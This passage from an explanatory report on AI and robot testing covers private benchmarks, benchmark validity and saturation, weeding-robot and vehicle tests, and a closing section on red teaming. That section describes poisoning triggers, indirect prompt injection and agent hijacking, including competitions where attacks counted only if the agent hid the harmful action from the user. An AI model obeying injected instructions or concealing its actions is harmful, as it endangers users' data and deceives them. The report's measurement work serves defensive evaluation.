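A stronger remedy is sequestered data, which the evaluator never gives to developers. NIST has long tested face recognition this way, and in July 2026 it launched a broader programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST (2026), a data provider submits a useful task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and model providers submit their models. NIST runs the models on the data and publishes each model's name and score, with a measure of uncertainty. The data provider learns which models do its task well, and the model providers learn how their models compare with one another.

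NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests, all of which combine images and text. One has 641 trials and concerns the control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. In another, with 10,000 trials, the model judges whether software has correctly identified the variants in a stretch of human DNA. In the third, with 3,000 trials, the model decides whether three video frames show a public safety event.

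The programme began with results for a single example model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases. It will first accept a very limited number of further tests and models, then a small number with more varied tasks, then a large number, and after that it will keep expanding. NIST eventually aims to have hundreds of tests but gives no dates. Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor score can choose not to take part.

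The early results also show a disadvantage of secrecy. In NIST's *AITE Test Results*, the example model has an average error rate of 0.56 on the DNA test, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.57. This figure averages the rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a set of variants, and blind guessing would give 0.50. A model that does reliably worse than guessing is probably making a systematic error, unless the fault is in the test. Anybody could look at the images in a public dataset to find out, but here outsiders depend on NIST and the data provider.

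Errors in a private benchmark can go unnoticed, as they did in FrontierMath, a mostly private set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems, and Epoch AI estimated from a second review of a random subsample that about one in 20 had an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of faulty problems at 42%. Public benchmarks contain errors too, but more people can notice them.

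Hidden test data may also be accessible to more people than a reader assumes. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but buyers should ask who has access to any test set described as private.

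Sequestering data seems worth the drawbacks when a developer has a strong incentive to score well and the cases are hard to replace. The evaluator can reduce these drawbacks by publishing a sample, as Epoch AI does with twelve problems, and by letting independent experts inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

### What the score measures

A benchmark with correct labels and no contamination can still measure the wrong thing. ACRE's designers addressed this by dividing the competition in two. *Quantitative Benchmarking in Agricultural Robotics*, by Bertoglio, Fontana and colleagues, distinguishes tests of a single function, such as telling plants apart, from tests of a whole task, such as weeding within a row. A robot that identifies plants accurately may still weed badly if its hoe arrives half a second late.

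For abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "safety", the gap between the test and the thing of interest is harder to see. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined the construct validity of 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 expert reviewers. Among their findings:

- 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
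- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- At least 27% took some of their cases from whatever was easily available.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Test questions chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on these questions is a poor guide to how it would do with numbers that make the arithmetic harder.

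The review makes eight recommendations. Designers should define the quality they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative cases, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark is relevant to real applications. Bean and colleagues apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics, though probably contaminated, since models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. They are more doubtful that a GSM8K score measures logical reasoning.

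The exact percentages deserve some caution. A second reviewer checked 46 of the articles, and the average kappa was 0.52, well below the 0.88 in the weed example, so the experts often disagreed about how to classify a benchmark. The review also covers only conference papers and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves. Still, disagreement among reviewers would not easily explain a figure as low as 16% for statistical comparisons.

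### Shared benchmarks for chatbots

Testers of language-model applications can share benchmarks, as testers of weed detectors can, although the testers in Singapore's pilot rarely used standard ones. One option is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether a general-purpose chatbot gives harmful answers in twelve hazard categories. For each language, it has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. This is a sensible compromise, since developers can learn what the prompts are like without seeing the official ones. A group of specially tuned AI models grades the answers.

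Most AILuminate grades are relative to a reference system. A chatbot is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating answers as the reference, and "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, of under 0.1%, or fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 prompts. If the reference system failed on 2% of prompts, a "Good" chatbot could fail on 1% to 3%, so a hospital would want the number as well as the grade. AILuminate also tests one question and one answer at a time, and it leaves out hazards such as bias that may only appear in longer conversations. It tests the underlying model, so it can't show whether the hospital's summaries omit allergies. A good grade in normal use also doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety fell for every model tested with prompts designed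 to defeat the safeguards.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, and so near the highest score anyone has reached, that it can no longer distinguish between them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high.

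The result depends heavily on how test cases are counted. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of their number, so 10,000 cases count as 100, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90%. The standard error is then about 4 points, R is 0.49, and the index is 0.78, which is high. With all 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.4 points, R is 4.9, and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although their order changed little. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 29.

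Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because of how saturation was calculated. The four private benchmarks were no less saturated than the public ones, but that sample is too small to show that secrecy doesn't help.

Since then, models have continued to approach the maximum score on even very hard tests. In September 2026, three months after Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, OpenAI reported that *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. OpenAI also reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles. That score, and therefore whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated, depends on the software that connects the model to the puzzles. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation behind the test recorded 62.7% with its standard set-up.

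One response is to make harder tests. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. A proof-checking program grades the answers, so the benchmark needs no answer key that could leak or contain mistakes. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and four other models solved none.

Harder tests help researchers to rank the best models, but they matter less for validation. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a chatbot meets its requirements. If the test cases are valid and uncontaminated, the hospital can learn this even from a test that every candidate passes. It must then choose between the candidates on other grounds, such as cost or results on its own patient records.

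## Tests in simulators, on test benches and in the field

A weed detector that scores well on photographs still has to work on a machine that shakes, gathers dust and must bring a hoe down in the right place. Testers of such machines use three settings. In a simulator, software replaces the machine, its surroundings or both, so testers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time. On a test bench or track, they put the real machine in a staged situation, with imitation plants or a dummy pedestrian, for example. At a real site, the machine runs in whatever weather, soil and traffic are there. Results from a real site are the closest to those in use, but testers have the least control there and can repeat tests the least.

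### A weeding machine on the bench

INRAE, the French agricultural research institute, runs a test bench for weeding machines at Montoldre. According to agrifoodTEF's *Qualification of Intelligent Weeding Technologies*, the bench imitates plots of maize, wheat, beans, mustard and chamomile. The customer brings a robot or a tractor attachment that kills weeds with blades, a laser, electricity or a targeted spray.

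INRAE checks perception and action separately. It checks perception by comparing the type and position the machine reports for each plant with what is on the bench, and action by checking whether the tool reached its target. Suppose the bench holds 100 weeds, the machine correctly locates 90, and its tool hits 81 of those. Each step succeeds 90% of the time, but 19 weeds remain. In a field, the tester would see those 19 weeds but could not easily tell that the camera had missed ten and the tool nine. The supplier needs to know this because camera misses may call for more training images and tool misses for a better-aimed tool.

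The work takes two to four weeks and can be done at any time of year, and the supplier can bring back a later version to test it on the same scene. INRAE prefers a technician from the manufacturer to configure and operate the machine, although its own staff can take over. That is sensible while the supplier is still improving the product, but it makes the test a little generous as validation, since most farmers won't have the technician's help. agrifoodTEF presents the bench as a step before field testing, not as a replacement for it.

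### Counting weeds before and after

In agrifoodTEF's Austrian field test, *Testing of weeding performance*, the testers first record the soil and the weather. They count the crops and weeds by hand or with automated tools, run the weeding machine, and count again. They report the number of plants and their coverage, which is the share of the ground under their leaves.

Suppose a strip has 40 maize plants and 50 weeds, and the weeds cover 4% of the ground. After a weeding machine passes, 38 maize plants and 10 weeds remain, and the weeds cover 2% of the ground. The machine has removed 80% of the weeds but only half of the weed cover, so it mostly killed small weeds. It has also destroyed 5% of the crop.

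The test can normally run only between April and June, and bad weather can delay it, so a supplier who misses the season may have to wait a year. The customer can choose the crop, the number of repetitions and the location, including a field of its own. Two suppliers' reports may therefore not be comparable, as with the image tests.

Testers have to fix many details to make a field test repeatable, even when the task is simple. ARRNet's *UGV* (2025), a protocol from a British network on the regulation of farm robots, tests whether a robot can take usable photographs of cauliflowers or similar crops. The plot is about 10 metres long, with plants 50 centimetres apart and a slope of no more than 10 degrees. The robot drives through it twice at 0.2 metres per second and takes 50 images each way, or about one a second. The testers do this at least three times, and a program grades every image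 for sharpness and exposure. The robot fails if fewer than 90% of the images in any of the six sets are acceptable. The testers also record the weather, the soil, the camera's height and any wheel slip. One gap in the protocol is that the program grades exposure only as "normal" or "overexposed", with no category for a photograph that is too dark.

### A commercial robot in a Finnish beet field

*Assessment of the Performance of a Field Weeding Location-Based Robot Using YOLOv8* (2024) reports a trial on two hectares of sugar beet in Finland in 2023. The robot, a FarmDroid FD20, sows beets 18 centimetres apart and later hoes around their recorded positions. It weeded one part of the field on seven days between 15 May and 11 July. The researchers treated another part with herbicide and left a third untreated as a control. They then photographed the field from a drone and trained an image-recognition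 model to count the beets and weeds.

On 5 July the robot's area averaged 4.3 weeds per square metre, the sprayed area averaged 1.4, and the untreated area had about twice as many as the robot's. The robot had cleared most of the weeds between the rows. Within a row, however, the researchers had set its blade to stay 4 centimetres from each beet on one side and 5 centimetres on the other, which put half of every 18-centimetre gap out of reach. The weeds there had little competition and grew large. Between 27 June and 5 July their number hardly changed, but the ground they covered roughly tripled, whereas weed cover in the sprayed area only doubled.

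The counting model found 80% of the labelled weeds, and 85% of its weed detections were correct. Missed weeds and false detections partly cancel out in a count, so the model would report about 94 weeds for every 100 real ones. The true error may be larger, because neighbouring photographs overlapped and the researchers split them at random between training and testing. In the untreated area, the leaves were so tangled that the researchers had to mark the weeds by hand. But these problems could not easily produce a threefold difference between the robot and the herbicide.

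It is harder to say how much of that difference the robot caused. The first successful drone survey was on 27 June, after the robot had weeded five times, so the researchers had no pre-weeding count like the Austrian one. They could not tell whether the robot's area had weedier patches because the robot weeded poorly or because there were more weeds there at the start.

The paper argues that tens of thousands of measurements allow stronger statistical conclusions than earlier trials, which sampled a few rows. That is true of this field, but every square metre had the same summer, robot and settings, so as evidence about other farms the trial is closer to one case than to 20,000. An earlier comparison of commercial weeding robots, which the paper cites, gives some support. It found 2 to 6 weeds per square metre after robots and 1 to 4 after herbicide. The Finnish researchers did not measure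 the yield, so a farmer still wouldn't know how much the extra weeds cost.

### Safety tests for farm robots

A weeding robot must also avoid hitting people. INRAE's AgroTechnoPôle, the centre that runs the weeding bench, has developed a series of tests under the name ARPA (Agricultural Robot Performance Assessment). Sanchez Vargas and Berducat (2023), in *Tests to evaluate agricultural technologies with embedded AI via AgrifoodTEF*, list four for safety:

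- ARPA 1 places a reference obstacle in the robot's detection zone and checks that the robot detects it and stops. The obstacle is a matt olive-green object made of PVC, which follows the standard ISO 18497.
- ARPA 2 checks that the sensors still work safely in fog, in rain and at night.
- ARPA 3 tests geofencing, meaning the robot's ability to stay inside its work area, whether the boundary is physical or virtual.
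- ARPA 4 checks that the robot detects human-shaped obstacles and stops for them.

Two further tests measure how accurately a robot follows a set path in a field or a farmyard while the testers introduce disturbances.

A standard obstacle lets testers compare robots fairly, and its olive green colour is presumably hard to spot among crops. But a developer can tune a robot to the obstacle, just as one can tune a model to a public benchmark. A robot that stops for a dummy might still miss somebody crouching in tall maize. A buyer should also ask whether the supplier has combined the tests, since a person may walk in front of the robot in fog.

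AgroTechnoPôle has published most of the protocols, but Sanchez Vargas and Berducat give no results for any robot. Demand for such tests will probably grow, because from January 2027 the EU's new machinery regulation requires an independent conformity assessment for six categories of high-risk machine.

### Factories, cities and power grids

The facilities for other sectors have published much more about their services than about their results. In manufacturing, the European Commission's *From Testing to Deployment* gives figures for one test at AI-MATTERS, where the software company CASP tested a program that plans the work of several robots at once. Reconfiguring the robots for a minor change took 5.5 hours, down from one to two months. The robots avoided every collision, the system never went down, and "motion planning accuracy" was 96%.

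The article doesn't define that accuracy or give the number of runs, which a reader needs to interpret the absence of collisions. By the rule of three, 30 runs without a collision would still be compatible with a collision rate of one in ten. Irida Labs, another AI-MATTERS customer, reports over 97% accuracy in identifying welding defects, but not precision and recall, which would be more useful to a manufacturer if defects are rare.

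The European Commission's *Rethinking AI for Cities through CitCom.ai* describes a project in Mechelen, Belgium, in which the company XenomatiX mapped more than 50 kilometres of cycle routes with laser scanners and cameras. The city can use the map to decide where repairs are most urgent. The article gives no error rate. When a reader asked in the comments how the validation protocols were designed, a member of the Belgian research centre imec discussed the aims of testing and pointed to the service catalogue, but described no protocol. The city could check the map by sending an inspector to a random sample of stretches and comparing the defects found. Elsewhere in the same network, the Danish Technological Institute offers to measure the stopping distances of mobile robots at different speeds and loads before they go into a real environment. This test is useful, but the description again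 covers only the service.

Testing in the energy sector is at an earlier stage. *AI Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) for the energy sector*, from CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, suggests using a digital twin of a local grid to test how it responds to shocks such as a cyberattack or a surge of renewable power, and having the eventual users help choose the scenarios and metrics. *A federated Artificial Intelligence testing and experimentation facility* (Sarmas, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents the EnerTEF platform as a response to the shortage of large, realistic places to test AI software for energy. CORDIS lists five main sites and three satellite sites for EnerTEF but no measured results, and it describes AI-EFFECT, a sister project, as still building its facility.

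### Scenarios for automated vehicles

Vehicle regulators have set out in more detail how to combine the three settings. A fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to prove its safety by mileage alone, so developers also test chosen situations, called scenarios. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules that make scenario tests part of certification. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that its manufacturer must support that claim with simulation, track tests and road trials.

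One version of the rules, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

The software company Foretellix quotes the main testing requirements in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Foretellix sells tools for meeting them, so it has an interest in making them sound demanding. The process starts with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself. For a driverless shuttle, this might be city streets with a limit of 50 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain.

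The manufacturer then generates scenarios within the ODD and at its limits. These scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that require prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures such as a broken sensor. Under the regulation, manufacturers should draw on recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation.

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out in front of it. If the shuttle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop. It will pass easily if the pedestrian is 40 metres away and fail at 10 metres, so neither test reveals much. The informative cases are near 21 metres, or near 26 metres on a wet road where the shuttle brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A good search therefore concentrates on the boundary between passing and failing, and has to find it again when the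 conditions change.

Next, the manufacturer measures coverage, or how well the scenarios represent the ODD. With two kinds of weather, two light conditions, six road layouts and five kinds of road user, the shuttle has 120 combinations. Testing 90 of them gives 75% coverage, but the missing 30 might be all those with both rain and darkness. A European Commission proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would have assessors look at the environment, the vehicle's skills, the type of scenario, the rules of the road and how these interact. According to the proposal, none of these alone can robustly document coverage.

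Coverage also does not measure how often a vehicle will fail. If the shuttle fails in one of the 120 combinations, it might crash every week or once in ten years, depending on how often that combination occurs on its route. The rules still require road trials, and ordinary driving is how testers learn which situations are common, so Foretellix's claim that miles driven are no longer evidence under the regulation seems too strong. But high mileage will not be enough without an account of what the vehicle encountered.

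The choice of test scenarios can change how a system is rated. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) compared the autopilots' results in deliberately critical situations with their results on the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of autopilots in a driving simulator. The two assessments differed significantly, partly because they generated test cases by different criteria and judged risk differently.

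Finally, an assessor checks whether the simulator, track and road tests together cover enough to support the manufacturer's safety case, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe. A gap in one setting can be acceptable if tests in another cover it. The assessor can also run confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), another Commission proposal would let the assessor choose the scenarios for these tests based on the vehicle's design and the claims in its safety case, and run some of them virtually.

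The manufacturer must state a target for coverage, but the coverage only has to be "reasonable". In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict test methods and pass marks. This flexibility is understandable when vehicles and cities differ so much, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. That judgement also affects other countries, because members of the 1958 agreement behind Regulation 185 can sell approved vehicles to one another without further checks, as CTV News explains.

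End-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, pose a newer difficulty. INRAE separates perception failures from action failures on its weeding bench, but a tester may be unable to do this with an end-to-end system. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan has asked the UN group to consider specific requirements for such systems because their decisions are hard to inspect and their behaviour is hard to reproduce.

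### Testing the simulator

All this depends on the simulator being accurate. Suppose a shuttle reacts in 0.5 seconds in the simulator but takes 0.7 seconds on the road, because its camera is slower to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. At 50 km/h, the extra 0.2 seconds adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance. If the pedestrian is 22 metres away, the shuttle would stop in time in the simulator but hit the pedestrian on the road.

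To validate a simulator, testers run the same scenario on a track and in software, then compare a relevant quantity, such as stopping distance. They need several track runs because real results vary. If five real stops took between 20.1 and 21.4 metres and the simulator gives 19.6, the simulator underestimates the distance, and testers should correct it or allow for the error. A match in one scenario is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate in rain or with another camera, so testers have to repeat the comparison across the conditions in which they want to rely on it.

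A three-year Swedish project did this with a Volvo XC90. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad (2025), in *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions*, explain that its partners carried out physical and virtual tests for five use cases in order to measure the gap between them. Their paper deals with the obstacles to measuring the gap, not with its size, and the obstacles help to explain why a trustworthy figure is hard to obtain. Participants named 17, among them:

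- Sensors failed during track tests, which greatly reduced the number of cases with complete results.
- The real and simulated logs used different time steps, so the analysts had trouble lining them up.
- There were too few runs per scenario to support statistically significant conclusions.
- Sensor suppliers kept details of their products secret, so the partners could not model the sensors' weaknesses accurately.

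Track time was scarce, so measurements were rushed and poorly documented. The participants suggested rehearsing the whole process before the real tests, booking spare days, and requiring simulated results to fall within statistical limits derived from the real runs. These views come from only seven workshop participants and ten survey respondents, but the group had just spent three years trying to compare simulated results with real ones.

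According to the University of York's guidance on automated driving, a validated simulator can justify less real-world testing, but some vehicle tests will always be necessary. Simulation is better at checking how a system reacts to known hazards than at revealing hazards that nobody has thought of. A programmer can add fog or a fallen branch to the simulator only after somebody has realised that it might matter.

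The new UN rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible, but the details are still developing. In October 2026, the European Commission gave the UN group a list of questions about testing and credibility for the next phase of its work, including some that the first version of the rules did not address.

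## Security tests with simulated attackers

Attackers can adapt to a system's defences, unlike hazards such as fog or fallen branches in a vehicle's path. If a chatbot mishandles one kind of document in 1,000, ordinary users will rarely encounter the fault, but an attacker who finds it can send that kind of document every time. The failure rate on a random sample of cases is therefore a poor measure of security. Testers instead use red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or break its rules.

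### Kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy, covers attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data and respond to it. The main classes are:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a finished model misreads it. Altered stop signs, for instance, have fooled image-recognition software into reporting speed limit signs.
- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. A poisoned model may work normally until it meets a trigger that the attacker chose.
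- Privacy attacks: the attacker questions a finished model to recover its training data, to find out whether a particular person's record was in that data, or to copy the model.
- Prompt injection: the attacker gives an LLM instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. In a direct attack, the attacker types them into the chat. In an indirect attack, the attacker hides them in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. (An agent is a system that can use tools, such as a mail program, to carry out tasks.)

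Direct attacks are a lesser concern for the hospital's chatbot because only staff can log in, but a referral letter from outside the hospital could contain an indirect attack.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that common machine-learning methods have no mathematical proofs of security like those behind some forms of encryption. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, so buyers depend heavily on how well those defences were tested.

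### Describing the attacker

A security score means little unless the tester specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and number of tries. For the hospital, the goal might be to make the chatbot send a patient's record to an outside address. Other attackers might want to make it give wrong advice or stop it working. In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, so the result is closer to the worst case. In a black-box test, the attacker sees only what an ordinary user would see, which is more typical of real attacks. Depending on their access, attackers might control the training data, a single letter in a patient's file, or only what they type in the chat window.

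The tester also needs tasks. AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich, pairs an ordinary task for the agent with a harmful one that the attacker wants it to carry out. The main result is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two rates can differ widely. For example, if an attacker makes 100 attempts on each of ten tasks and succeeds once on each, the rate is 1% of attempts but 100% of tasks.

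### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose a hidden instruction has a 2% chance of working each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So a rate that looks low for one email becomes 87% for an attacker who can send 100 emails at almost no cost.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If half the tasks have a 4% success rate per attempt and the other half are immune, the average is still 2%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on each task will succeed on only about 49% of them. Measured results show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on this Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures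 would have been 38% and 99%. Testers can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one, so they have to measure it.

### NIST's agent-hijacking test

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines how much the choice of attacks affects test results. CAISI tested an agent powered by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The agent worked in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking.

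The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases in the workspace. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the workspace's ordinary tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, which showed that it did not work only on the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. A buyer who had relied on the original benchmark would have underestimated a determined attacker's success rate by a factor of about seven.

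CAISI also looked separately at five harmful tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The agent often ran a malicious program, which could enable many other attacks. It seldom stole large amounts of data, but such a theft would do a lot of damage. Because an average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom, a separate rate for each harm, listed beside its likely consequences, would be more useful to the hospital.

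When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt on every task had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have been almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder for the attacker than others.

### Public competitions

A small team of testers may miss attacks that others would think of. Public competitions bring in more attackers and pay them for success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with prizes worth $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 leading models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. AI systems judged the attempts first, and experts from the British and American government institutes handled appeals.

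Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model broke its rules at some point. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. Both are higher than 3.4%, the result of dividing 62,000 by 1.8 million, presumably because the published rates count user sessions, which can contain several attempts. The gap between direct and indirect attacks also appears in newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones.

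*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition that focused on indirect attacks and set a stricter standard for success. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. A program checked the action, and an LLM judge scored the answer. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

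Results for the most and least resistant models show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that produced the harmful action, hidden or not | about 2% | about 16% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% | 100% |

The hospital would probably want the middle row, since a leaked record matters whether or not the chatbot mentions it. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with step-by-step reasoning switched on, while most of the models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ran without it.

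Participants saw the models under random names, which helped keep reputation from influencing which ones they attacked. This was useful because staff of several companies with models in the competition co-wrote the paper. But participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people contributed disproportionately. In four of five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, all the attacks in the group came from one person.

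The published margins of error are also too narrow, because attempts by the same few people are related, just as ten histories from one patient are. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% against agents that use tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That is about the width a tester would get by treating every attempt as independent.

### Known attacks and new ones

The easiest security test to run is a benchmark with a fixed list of known attacks. But developers can learn to block those attacks without removing the underlying weakness, and real attackers can change their approach. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

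Test results also depend on which model the attacks originally worked on. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. Those that had succeeded against the relatively weak Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A test using only the attacks that worked on Qwen would therefore have given Claude Opus 4.5 a perfect score. The full list also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done worst in the live competition, but on the list it failed less often than Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

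Adaptive attacks have their own drawback, because the score depends on the attacker's skill. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because participants knew the target action and could read the preceding conversation. This seems too strong, since stronger attackers have done better on the same kind of test. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that an automated attacker succeeded on 28.6% of first attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with an average of 1.0% for the human participants. The comparison somewhat overstates the program's advantage, because the human average includes beginners and failed experiments, but 1.0% can't be an upper bound. *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that an attacking model trained by OpenAI substantially outperformed the human red-teamers on the competition's scenarios.

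Attackers will probably continue to improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measured success over 150 attempts and found that more capable models were better attackers. A success rate measured with last year's attacker may therefore understate how often attacks would succeed now, even if the tested system hasn't changed.

Test designers can keep results partly comparable by fixing everything except the attack. Each system faces the same scenarios and scoring rule, and the attacker has the same knowledge and number of tries each time but can respond to what the system does. *AutoPI* (2026) presents a method for turning a benchmark with fixed attacks into this kind of adaptive test. Gray Swan published the software for its competition scenarios but kept most of the successful attacks private. It planned to add new scenarios and models in regular competitions.

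Standard lists of attacks also need replacing once models resist nearly all of them. Gray Swan turned the 2025 competition into ART, a benchmark of 4,700 attacks. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Claude models came close to saturating it, and a benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks took its place. On the new benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the newer model resists those attacks better, but not that a new attacker would succeed only 2% of the time.

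Ideally, a buyer would see results from both a standard list, to compare products, and an adaptive attacker, to judge how secure the chosen product is. Some developers now commission both kinds of test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the competition's test environment, an automated attacker called Shade and a public bug bounty among the outside evaluations of its model.

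Testers should also specify the setting when they report results. The news site VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's published rates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6%, depending on where the model was working and on the number of attempts (up to 200).

### When no attack succeeds

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.3% for the share of similar scenarios in which the same attackers would succeed. This limit doesn't apply to better attackers, because the testers didn't sample their attempts.

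More attempts don't solve this problem. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts on an AI assistant had failed. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.05% on the success rate, but Willison still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated approach might work. His caution is justified, because the result shows only that the assistant resisted the people who tried. That is useful to know if the hospital expects attackers of about the same skill.

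### The cost of a defence

A chatbot that refuses to read any document has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. Testers therefore also run ordinary tasks without an attack, once with the defence switched off and once with it on. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection Defense on DoomArena*, a public leaderboard, shows how widely the results can vary for one underlying model:

| Defence | Usefulness score without an attack | Attack success rate |
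|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 88.9% |
| CausalArmor | 71.0 | 3.7% |
| PiGuard | 55.1 | 5.6% |
| Repeat Prompt | 65.0 | 72.7% |

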